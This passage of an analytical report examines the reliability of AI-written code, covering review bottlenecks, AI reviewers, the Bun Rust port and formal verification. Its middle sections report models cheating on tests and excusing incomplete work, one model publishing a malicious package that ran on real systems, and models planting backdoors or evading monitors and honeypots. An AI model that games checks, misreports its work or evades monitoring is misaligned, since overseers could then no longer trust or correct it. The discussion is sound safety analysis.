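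If a model writes the same weakness into small programs at 1,000 companies, an attacker who works out how to exploit one program may be able to exploit the others, even though each has only a few users. A canary release at one company won't reveal the fault to the other 999. But a mistake that a model makes repeatedly is easier to look for. Wang and colleagues suggest finding out which bugs a given model systematically produces, then designing languages and checking tools that rule those bugs out. Once developers know the pattern, they can search all their code for it, including code that people wrote.

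## What review before merging can and cannot establish

Searching for known patterns only finds faults that somebody has already described. For everything else, most projects rely on review.

### What a reviewer sees

The engineer who reviews the repaired export button sees the changed lines with some unchanged lines around them, the agent's explanation and the test results. The reviewer can open other files but has to work out which ones matter. Suppose the agent fixed the export by altering a shared function that formats dates. The exported files now look right, and the tests pass. But a separate program that sends reminders about unpaid invoices uses the same function and needs the old format. That program does not appear in the change, so the reviewer will catch the problem only if they know or ask what else uses the function.

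Reviewers also read source code, while customers run the package that the build system makes from it. Compiler settings and outside libraries can make the package behave differently from what a reviewer would expect from reading the source. And as the Microsoft outage showed, a reviewer can't know what traffic the code will have to handle months later.

### What human reviewers find

Most review comments are not about bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million review discussions from popular GitHub projects and removed those that were too short, came from bots or had other obvious problems. They sampled 8,639 of the rest and used a language model to pick out 865, or one in ten, in which a reviewer pointed out a bug that the author then fixed. The others dealt with style, naming, tests, small improvements, or worries that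 the replies cleared up.

The true share could be somewhat higher, because the model may have discarded real bugs. The researchers checked 40 bugs from their finished collection by hand and judged 37 valid, but that sample didn't include any bugs the model had discarded.

Comments about design can still prevent later mistakes, and reviewing teaches engineers how the code works. Yang and colleagues summarise earlier research that links wider participation in review to fewer defects after release, though part of that link may be because careful teams also do other things well. The same body of research found that larger changes get a smaller proportion of useful comments, so review may help less if agents write larger changes.

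None of this gives the share of bugs that review catches. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many bugs each change contained, including those nobody has found.

### When the code outgrows the reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

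| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed per developer per month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company had also grown, so total volume rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each one doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Silent approval can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped looking at the code. Still, it would be odd if twice as much code gave each reviewer no more to comment on.

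If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, reading all of one developer's monthly output would have taken about 13 hours before the target and 31 hours in April 2026. The rate is only an illustration, since reading speed varies a great deal with the code and the reader. The company could have found those hours, but they would have used up a good part of the time that AI saved.

Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the typical rate for those with such traces was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so a few very productive people may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found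 that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without any explicit review.

However, reviewers don't always approve AI-written code without scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the work of four out of five agents drew more comments than human work, though projects merged it faster on average. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

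### Why a flat revert rate doesn't settle the matter

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since we would expect more reversals if rushed review had let many more bad changes through. They add that such measures do not capture defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain.

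Like Kraishan's 90-day count, the revert rate mostly misses latent faults. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes within a few weeks, and another 0.1% contain a fault that will take a year to appear. If AI raises that 0.1% to 0.2%, the revert rate stays at 2% all year. Most of the AI-written code in the study was months old when the data ended, because its use rose most steeply after November 2025.

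When an old fault appears, engineers often write a fix instead of reverting the change, as Microsoft's engineers had to. By the study's estimate for April 2026 usage, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs. After adjusting for how busy developers were, they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, though that comparison covers two weeks at most.

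A company that merges more changes will acquire more faults even if its fault rate stays constant. If one change in 1,000 carries a latent fault, merging three times as many changes adds latent faults three times as fast, though the company's percentages can all still look good.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, popularised several measures companies use to judge how well they release software. He et al. point out that these measures are based on the assumption that people write the code. A company could score well on them without noticing that its engineers no longer read most of the code it ships.

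### More code, but not many more releases

Review is one of several human steps that slow the release of AI-written code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that this extra activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For the interactive agents, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew.

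Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value so far below one means that they mostly have to work together. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* start at 1 and matter equally, output is

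(½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If AI effort (*A*) rises by 180% and human effort (*H*) stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights, but they illustrate why a company that wants much more from its agents will be tempted to remove human steps, including review.

The bottleneck is partly reassuring for anyone worried about released code, because much of the extra code never reaches users. The researchers found no increase in total app usage across four app marketplaces.

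### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, shows how much a team can do with very little human reading of the code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers have to free memory by hand, and their mistakes kept making Bun crash or leak memory. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes.

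*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once under one engineer, rewrote Bun in 11 days from start to merge. At their fastest, the agents wrote 400 lines in under 20 seconds. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, to read it, and another 2,500 hours to read the more than one million lines that Sumner's merged change added.

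Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he couldn't read it all. He put most of his effort into the process that produced the code. When the agents began substituting empty functions for ones that wouldn't compile, he changed their instructions instead of repairing each function.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the changed lines, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code gave another library a block of memory to free later, then freed the block immediately. The library would have used memory that no longer belonged to it and then freed it a second time.

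The team relied even more on tests. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so the team could run it on both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he checked that no tests had been skipped or deleted.

These conditions were unusually good because the agents had a working program to copy and years of tests recording what it should do. An agent adding a new feature has neither, so somebody has to decide what the correct behaviour is before any test can check it.

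By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the code that added a file to a list was inside an assertion, a check that a result is as expected. Zig runs the code inside such an assertion in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the release build, so the program added the file in the development build but not in the one customers got. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have found them nearly identical.

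Another fault affected only large projects. An agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects hit that limit.

Claude Code has run on the port since 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the switch. Willison found an unreleased version number of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping the port early. Prisma, a company that runs Bun on its servers, reported that the port fixed a serious memory leak and a failure to recover database connections. The first stable version of the port, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August.

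Later releases look fairly ordinary. Bun (2026) listed 202 issues fixed in version 1.4.1, and version 1.4.2 repaired two faults that 1.4.1 introduced, one of which stopped some programs from loading. Bun doesn't attribute either fault to the port. The record so far is good, though it comes largely from a team whose owner sells the AI that did the work. A few months of use also can't rule out faults like the ones that took down Microsoft's servers.

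### How well AI reviewers find faults

Yang and colleagues used their collection of known bugs to test AI reviewers. In each task, the reviewer got a project as it stood before a faulty change, the change itself and its description, but no hint that the change contained a bug. The reviewer passed if one of its five most important comments identified the bug. The collection had 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from private code at one large company.

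On the open-source tasks, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people noticed only after merging. The 64.2% is impressive because those bugs had already got past whatever review the project gave them.

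These numbers allow a rough comparison. Let *c* be the share of known bugs that human reviewers catch. People working alone miss 1 − *c*. An AI reviewer working alone misses

0.204*c* + 0.358(1 − *c*).

The AI does better whenever *c*, the share of bugs that people catch, is below about 76%. If people catch half the bugs, they miss 50%, the AI misses 28%, and the two together miss 18%. So the case for adding an AI reviewer is much stronger than the case for removing the human one, provided that people don't check less carefully because a machine is also checking. Nobody knows *c*, and it probably falls as reviewers get busier.

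An AI reviewer may do worse in practice than on the benchmark. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the rest of the project. The models' training data may also have included some of the public projects, and even the fixes. The benchmark counts only bugs that somebody has found, so it can't measure performance on faults that haven't been triggered yet. It also doesn't measure how many of the other four comments wasted a reader's time when one of five identifies a bug.

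False alarms and trivial comments can take up developers' time. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at companies, developers acted on many automated comments but took longer to finish the pull requests. Newer models may do better on both counts.

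The AI reviewers were weaker on large or mixed changes, on bugs that depended on code elsewhere, and on changes that were themselves bug fixes. The weakness on bug fixes would have mattered at Microsoft and Cloudflare. The reviewers also sometimes relied on misleading comments in the code. They mostly read code and rarely ran it. The best reviewer ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps, although running a program can reveal what reading it doesn't.

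Better review may also fail to reduce the number of bugs that reach users if the volume of code grows. At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. If bugs rose in proportion and an AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the bugs that would previously have escaped review, users would still encounter about 1.1 times as many bugs as before (3.1 × 0.358).

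### Should people stop reading code?

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has a rule that humans must not review code. People who take this position want scenario tests and automated review to replace human review. A scenario test checks whether the finished program lets a customer do something they want to do, such as export last year's accounts.

There are good reasons to ban human code review and rely on scenario tests. Human reviewers already approve many changes without comment, and a nominal review may be worse than none if it convinces others that someone has checked the code. A scenario test runs on the built program, so it can catch a missing step that no reader would notice. It also runs again on every later version, whereas a person who has approved a change seldom returns to it. At Moonwell, human and AI reviewers both missed a wrong price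 that a simple test would have caught. A firm ban also forces engineers to build good tests, because they can't rely on reading the code.

Scenario tests check only the cases somebody thought to include, so they would catch the problem with the invoice reminders in the earlier example only if somebody had written a test for them. Reviewers can overlook cases too, but a person reading the change might ask what else uses the date function and find a case that isn't on the list. An AI reviewer might do the same, though it may share the author's mistakes if it runs on the same model. Agents also need to be kept from seeing the scenarios, or they may write code that handles those cases and little else.

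Human review keeps somebody familiar with the code. Without it, when a fault appears months later, engineers who have never read the program must rely on an AI to explain it, just when they have most reason to doubt its work. This is a stronger reason to keep people involved than the one Yang and colleagues give, which is that their best AI reviewer missed some bugs. People miss bugs too, and by the calculation above an AI reviewer could beat them.

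The dispute is partly about which changes reviewers should spend their limited time reading. Yang and colleagues advise giving complex changes more attention from both people and machines. Permissions matter too, so a short change to a price feed may deserve an hour of an engineer's time, while a thousand lines that draw charts and have no access to anything else can probably be released if they pass their tests.

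## When the author of the code may intend harm

Nearly all the faults described so far were accidents. An author can also plant a backdoor, a deliberate weakness in software that someone can use later. People have done this to widely used code, including the compression library XZ Utils. A model that writes most of a company's code has far more opportunities to plant a backdoor than any one programmer, but this matters only if something leads the model to do it.

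Words such as "want" and "intend" are shorthand when they describe a model. Here, a model intends an effect if it writes code because the code would have that effect, and would write something else if it wouldn't. A model can intend an effect in this sense without having feelings or disliking anyone.

### Three kinds of author

A mistaken author tries to write correct code and sometimes fails. A test-passer writes whatever passes the checks, and correct code is only one way to do that. A saboteur also needs its code to pass the checks, but only so that the code can do what the saboteur wants after release.

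Suppose each of them repairs the export button. The mistaken author may forget that a customer's name can contain a comma. The test-passer may write code that produces exactly the file the project's test expects but leaves other customers' exports broken. The saboteur probably makes the button work for everybody, because a complaint would lead an engineer to read the code.

| Author | Where to expect faults | When they are likely to appear |
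|---|---|---|
| Mistaken author | Anywhere, but more often in difficult code | Whenever their triggers happen to occur, in tests or in use |
| Test-passer | Wherever the checks don't look | Often soon after release, when customers do things that the tests left out |
| Saboteur | In a few places where the code has useful permissions | Under conditions that the author chose, or when somebody searches for them |

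An engineer's response to a fault should depend on the author's intent. A mistake calls for a repair and perhaps a search for similar mistakes. If an agent has rigged its output to satisfy a test, the other tests it passed are suspect too. A backdoor would be a reason to re-examine everything the same model had written, including code that worked well.

It may be impossible to tell from the code alone whether its author intended harm. The flaw in OpenClaw that let a stranger in using someone else's display name would look the same whether the author missed it or put it there deliberately. An oversight is much more likely, because programmers often make such mistakes.

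There is good evidence that AI models are sometimes test-passers. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its runs on a set of long programming tasks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, said this was probably more than double the rate of the previous model, Opus 4.5, but warned that the comparison was not rigorous. It also found that Opus 4.6 often excused incomplete work by calling a problem "expected" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation could easily accept these excuses.

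The same model can act with harmful intent on some occasions and not on others. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 (February 2026) allows for a model that persistently pursues a dangerous goal, one that does so only in some situations, and one that makes an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. Anthropic considers the second kind harder to rule out because its tests may not include the situation that triggers the behavior.

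### What a clean test is worth

The 3/*n* bound on a program's failure rate assumes that the trial samples the conditions of later use. This is often roughly true when the fault is a mistake, because the author didn't choose what triggers it and it is as likely to appear in a test as under the same conditions on a customer's machine. A saboteur has a reason to choose a trigger that will occur in later use but not in the trial.

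Let *q* be the chance that one test triggers a certain fault, if the program has it. After *n* clean tests, the odds that the program has the fault are

odds before testing × (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose that one program in 1,000 has the fault. If the fault is accidental and each test has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering it, 5,000 clean tests reduce the probability that a program has it to about one in 150,000. If the author has made sure that the fault never shows in tests, the probability is still one in 1,000, even after five million tests of the same kind.

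Volkswagen's diesel cars illustrate the problem, although people wrote their software. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the software detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing if the laboratory tests had been repeated. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

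Tests that the author can't anticipate therefore recover some of the lost evidence. They work well against a test-passer, which plans only for the checks it expects. If a team hides half its tests from the agent, code written to pass the visible half will probably fail some of the others. A canary release should also expose such code quickly if customers use the parts that the tests missed. Neither method helps much against a saboteur unless the hidden tests or the canary release happen to include the condition it chose.

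Tests of the model have the same problem. Before release, a developer may put a model in staged situations to check whether it writes harmful code. If the model can detect that a situation is staged, which researchers call evaluation awareness, its behaviour there is a poor guide to its behaviour at work. Running more of the same tests does not solve this problem for programs or for models.

### The argument from incentives

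There is a serious argument that coding agents are unlikely to be saboteurs. Developers train a model partly by rewarding it, usually with a score for each attempt at a task. If the score is final before the code leaves the sandbox, nothing the code does later can change it, so an agent that cares only about that score has no reason to prefer one later effect to another.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter developed this idea mathematically in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They describe an idealised agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator sets it tasks and enters a reward for its answers. BoMAI works in episodes and chooses its actions only to maximise the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, so the reward is final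 before the operator can take anything out of the room.

BoMAI still has to learn how its surroundings work, and it could get this wrong. Its reward could depend on what the operator types, or on some event in the outside world after the door opens. Both hypotheses may fit every past episode equally well, but an agent acting on the second would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses for the memory needed to compute them. A hypothesis that tracks the outside world should need more memory, so with a suitable penalty the agent eventually stops using it.

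The result rests on several assumptions, and coding agents satisfy only some of them.

| Assumption | Coding agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing gets out before the episode ends | Often true of a well-built sandbox, but false of an agent with access to live systems |
| The reward is final before anything gets out | True where tests in the sandbox determine the score, but false if the developer rewards what happens after a merge |
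| The agent pursues only the current episode's reward | Uncertain, because rewarding a model doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward |
| The agent's hypotheses include a correct account of its surroundings | No clear equivalent in a language model |
| Hypotheses that involve the outside world need more memory | No clear equivalent, since ordinary training has no such penalty |

The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it holds only after enough episodes. It doesn't rule out harm while BoMAI is still learning.

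Developers have the most control when they decide what to reward in training. Anthropic says it avoids training tasks that run for extremely long periods or act on the real world, because these could encourage a model to seek power. To check this, the company had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training environment and rate its danger from 0 to 100. Where the check ran, no environment scored above 18. METR learned that the check had failed for 4% of the environments, and that people at Anthropic had looked at those and found nothing more worrying. It recommended using several different models for such checks, since a single model might miss something important.

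Developers will face pressure to give up this protection. Tests in a sandbox miss latent faults, so a developer might prefer to reward agents for code that still runs without trouble six months after release. This would probably teach agents to write more reliable software, but it would also make their reward depend on what happens in the world after release, a connection that Cohen and colleagues set out to remove.

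The weakest assumption is that the agent pursues its reward at all. BoMAI does so by definition. A language model first learns from huge amounts of human writing, then developers adjust it with rewards and other methods, and nobody can yet inspect the finished model and tell what it will pursue. When it later repairs an export button for a customer, it usually isn't receiving rewards anyway. METR raised a related objection that the February report focused too much on goals from reward-based training, when harmful goals might also come from the earlier stages. It withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

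The argument from incentives is a reason to worry less about backdoors, but not a reason to expect good code. Even if all its assumptions held, it would only rule out deliberate sabotage. An agent with no interest in what happens after release has no reason to harm customers or to protect them. It would write code to pass the tests, and its faults would be concentrated where the checks are weakest.

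### How Anthropic assesses backdoors in its own code

Anthropic's February report examines whether Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. In one of the eight pathways it considers, the model plants backdoors in Anthropic's systems that later AI models could use. Anthropic had already considered this pathway for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025).

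The plan would work only if later models could easily find the backdoor, Anthropic's staff would struggle to notice it, and it made the company's systems much easier to break into than they already are. Meeting all three conditions would be hard. A later model far more capable than people could probably find accidental vulnerabilities by itself, so a planted one would add little. Vulnerabilities that stay in ordinary code for years, as they did in the open-source projects, support this point and also show how long people can miss a weakness that nobody tried to hide.

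Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 would need great skill at avoiding suspicion, as well as considerable strategic thinking, many attempts, or both. It lists three protections and rates each as moderate, the middle of its three grades.

Opus 4.6 appears to have no inclination to sabotage. Anthropic found no sign of consistent harmful goals in the model, and saw no competent sabotage when it tested the model with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Some of these involved important internal code. Such behaviour is possible, at least in simulations, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe experimental scenarios in which frontier models working as agents covertly changed code.

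Anthropic also monitors the model's work. Engineers see much of what the model does as they work with it, an automatic system examines some Claude Code sessions afterwards, and further checks cover pull requests. Anthropic says it reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than early research code. It argues that catching even a fairly small share of attempts would probably be enough, because one discovery would lead the company to search for the rest.

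That argument depends on the number of attempts. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *d*, the chance of catching any one attempt, is 10%, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is about 88%. Monitoring therefore works much better against a model that tries often and clumsily than against one that waits for a single good opportunity. Anthropic rates this pathway as requiring few but complex actions, so the case for safety relies heavily on the model being unable to handle that complexity.

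The remaining protection is ordinary security, such as limits on traffic to the internet and between groups of computers. Like least privilege, it works even if nobody has found the backdoor or knows what the model intended.

Three moderate protections could add up to a strong one if they failed independently, but two of these share a weakness. A model that was good at being subtle could hide its inclinations during honeypot tests and slip a backdoor into a pull request unnoticed. Anthropic's confidence in both protections rests partly on its finding that Opus 4.6 struggles with subtlety. The third protection, the network limits, depends less on the model lacking that skill.

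These ratings cover catastrophes that begin inside a leading AI company or a similarly powerful organisation, not the chance that a model will leave a weakness in a customer's accounting program. Anthropic has more monitoring than most companies and knows its own models better, so a small business can't assume it has the same protections.

### Where METR agreed and objected

METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March 2026 versions of the report and had access to the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. In its second review, METR agreed that the backdoor pathway adds little catastrophic risk and found the reasoning and information on that pathway sufficient. It also agreed with the overall rating of "very low but not negligible".

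METR's objections concern the supporting evidence. It expects that models can recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios and honeypots as artificial, and thinks the company should have studied how this affects their behaviour. It also pointed to misconduct that the alignment assessment had not caught, including the cheating on programming tasks. Cheating to pass a test is very different from planting a backdoor, but an assessment that missed the cheating could miss other things too.

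METR also thought that Anthropic had done too little to establish what Opus 4.6 can't do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up may have pressured them.

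METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's assessment. This is in tension with its agreement about backdoors, because Anthropic cites the same section of the report as evidence that the model would be too clumsy to avoid its monitors. The two positions are consistent if METR thinks the other protections are enough, but it doesn't say so. It recommended extending the automatic monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it, and having people try to defeat the review of pull requests.

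METR was more confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often, but weak evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur's code might do nothing unusual for months. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could in theory act only in ways that stay unnoticed long after release, but thinks current models are very unlikely to reach this point without earlier, clumsier failures that would give a warning.

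Anthropic could also veto publication of the review. METR says the company used its control only to have one minor point reworded, and that the missing detail didn't affect any major conclusion. METR plans to move towards an arrangement without a general veto.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall rating changed little for a year and then rose.

| Period | Main models | Overall risk, in Anthropic's judgement |
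|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) also includes the February rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the August edition came out on the 14th and described the situation up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents.

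The rating covers all eight pathways together and applies to newer, more capable models than Opus 4.6, so the change doesn't mean that Anthropic found a backdoor. Neither "very low" nor "low" comes with a probability, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold.

The August report relies even more openly on the models' inability to act in secret. Its central claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest follows from this claim, because a lack of observed sabotage is reassuring only if Anthropic would probably have observed it. The report also assumes that a model that intends harm would usually try more than once, and that many of its attempts would be visible to monitors. That assumption is natural for an author that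 makes honest mistakes or one that writes code just to pass tests, but a patient saboteur is the author most likely to violate it.

### The package that left a test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. During these tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python code, and the package ran on 15 outside systems.

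A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's explanation. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The code was deliberately harmful, so this was more than a programming mistake. But if the explanation is right, the model was pursuing the test's goal and didn't believe there were any outside systems to harm, which makes it closer to a model trying to pass a test than to a saboteur. The explanation relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused its behaviour.

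The incident is clearer evidence against two assumptions. The package reached other people's machines during the test, but the incentive argument depends on nothing getting out before the episode ends. Mythos 5 also apparently behaved worse because it thought it was being tested, whereas researchers who worry about evaluation awareness mostly expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

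According to the letter, the earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic didn't discover it for about three months. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These were security tests, not everyday programming, so different monitors may have applied. Still, three months is a long time for an openly malicious action to go unnoticed, given that the company's argument about backdoors depends on noticing much subtler ones.

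## Evidence about the code itself: proofs, qualified tools and build records

Monitoring an author can fail even when the misconduct isn't hidden, as Anthropic's three-month delay showed. Engineers can also gather evidence about the code and how it was built. This evidence holds regardless of who wrote the code or what they intended. People still have to trust something, but at best they can trust something small enough to check instead of a large program that nobody fully understands.

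### A specification, a proof and a checker

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A separate program, the checker, confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Suppose the accounting program has to find a customer's largest payment. Its code takes the first payment as *m*, goes through the others in order and replaces *m* whenever it reaches a larger one. For any list with at least one payment, the specification has two conditions:

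1. *m* is at least as large as every payment in the list.
2. *m* is one of the payments in the list.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after *k* payments, *m* is the largest of those *k*. It is true for *k* = 1, when *m* is the only payment so far. If it is true for *k*, it is also true for *k* + 1, because the code replaces *m* with the next payment if that payment is larger and otherwise keeps *m*. When the code reaches the end of the list, *m* therefore meets both conditions.

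The proof covers every possible list, including those with triggers that a saboteur picked to avoid the tests. No number of tests can do this. Almost any test would miss a backdoor that gave a false answer whenever the list contained a payment of exactly $4,381.07, but the backdoor would break the step from *k* to *k* + 1, so the checker would reject the proof.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, distinguishes two ways of producing such proofs. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the programmer supplies hints such as the invariant, and an automatic solver looks for the remaining steps. In Lean, the author writes commands that guide the system through the proof. Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq, works similarly.

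Anyone who relies on a proof still has to trust the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the machine that runs the code. A proof also covers only what the specification includes, and most specifications leave out running time and memory use. Even if Microsoft had proved that its gateway fix forwarded every connection correctly, the servers might still have seized up in November.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

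Checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding one can take years. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses this difference to let a computer run a program from a source it does not trust. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may access only certain parts of memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks that it does. This requires no cryptography or outside authority, and the program can arrive as a ready-to-run binary.

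If someone tampers with the program in transit, the proof will normally no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether the author was careless or malicious.

A proof can move with the code to another machine, whose operator decides what must be proved. This addresses part of the difficulty with sandboxes, which stay behind when the code moves.

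The recipient still has to trust the checker, its description of the machine, and the policy. Safety policies usually cover only basic properties, so a price feed like Moonwell's could satisfy every rule about memory and still be faulty.

### What a proof removed from a compiler

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, is one of the best tests of what proofs achieve in practice. People wrote both the compiler and its proof, long before coding agents existed. Its main theorem concerns any source program *p* that avoids undefined behaviour, meaning operations such as division by zero to which the C standard gives no meaning. If CompCert translates *p* into the assembly program *a*, then

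behaviours(*a*) ⊆ behaviours(*p*),

so the translated program does nothing observable that the source program did not allow.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with their tool Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

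This kind of testing fails if the compilers all make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to worry about that, but the Csmith team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

The team found six faults in CompCert's front end that made the compiler produce wrong code. The front end reads the source program, and the proof did not cover it at the time. One fault made the compiler evaluate −1 ≤ 1 as false in certain expressions, because it treated −1 as a very large positive number.

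Another problem was in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers too large to fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described, which differed slightly from the real one. The assembler, the program that turns assembly into machine code, caught the error.

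The researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code faults in CompCert's verified middle stages and found none, though they had found many in the same stages of other compilers. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code faults, partly because its main developer had extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the tests provide little evidence about those features. Still, the faults the researchers did find in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover or where its assumptions were wrong, as we would expect if the proof worked.

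### How well AI systems write verified programs

Verification is still rare because it takes so much work. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, spread over five years. If AI can do most of this work, proofs could become practical for much more software.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. A model usually got five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

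| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
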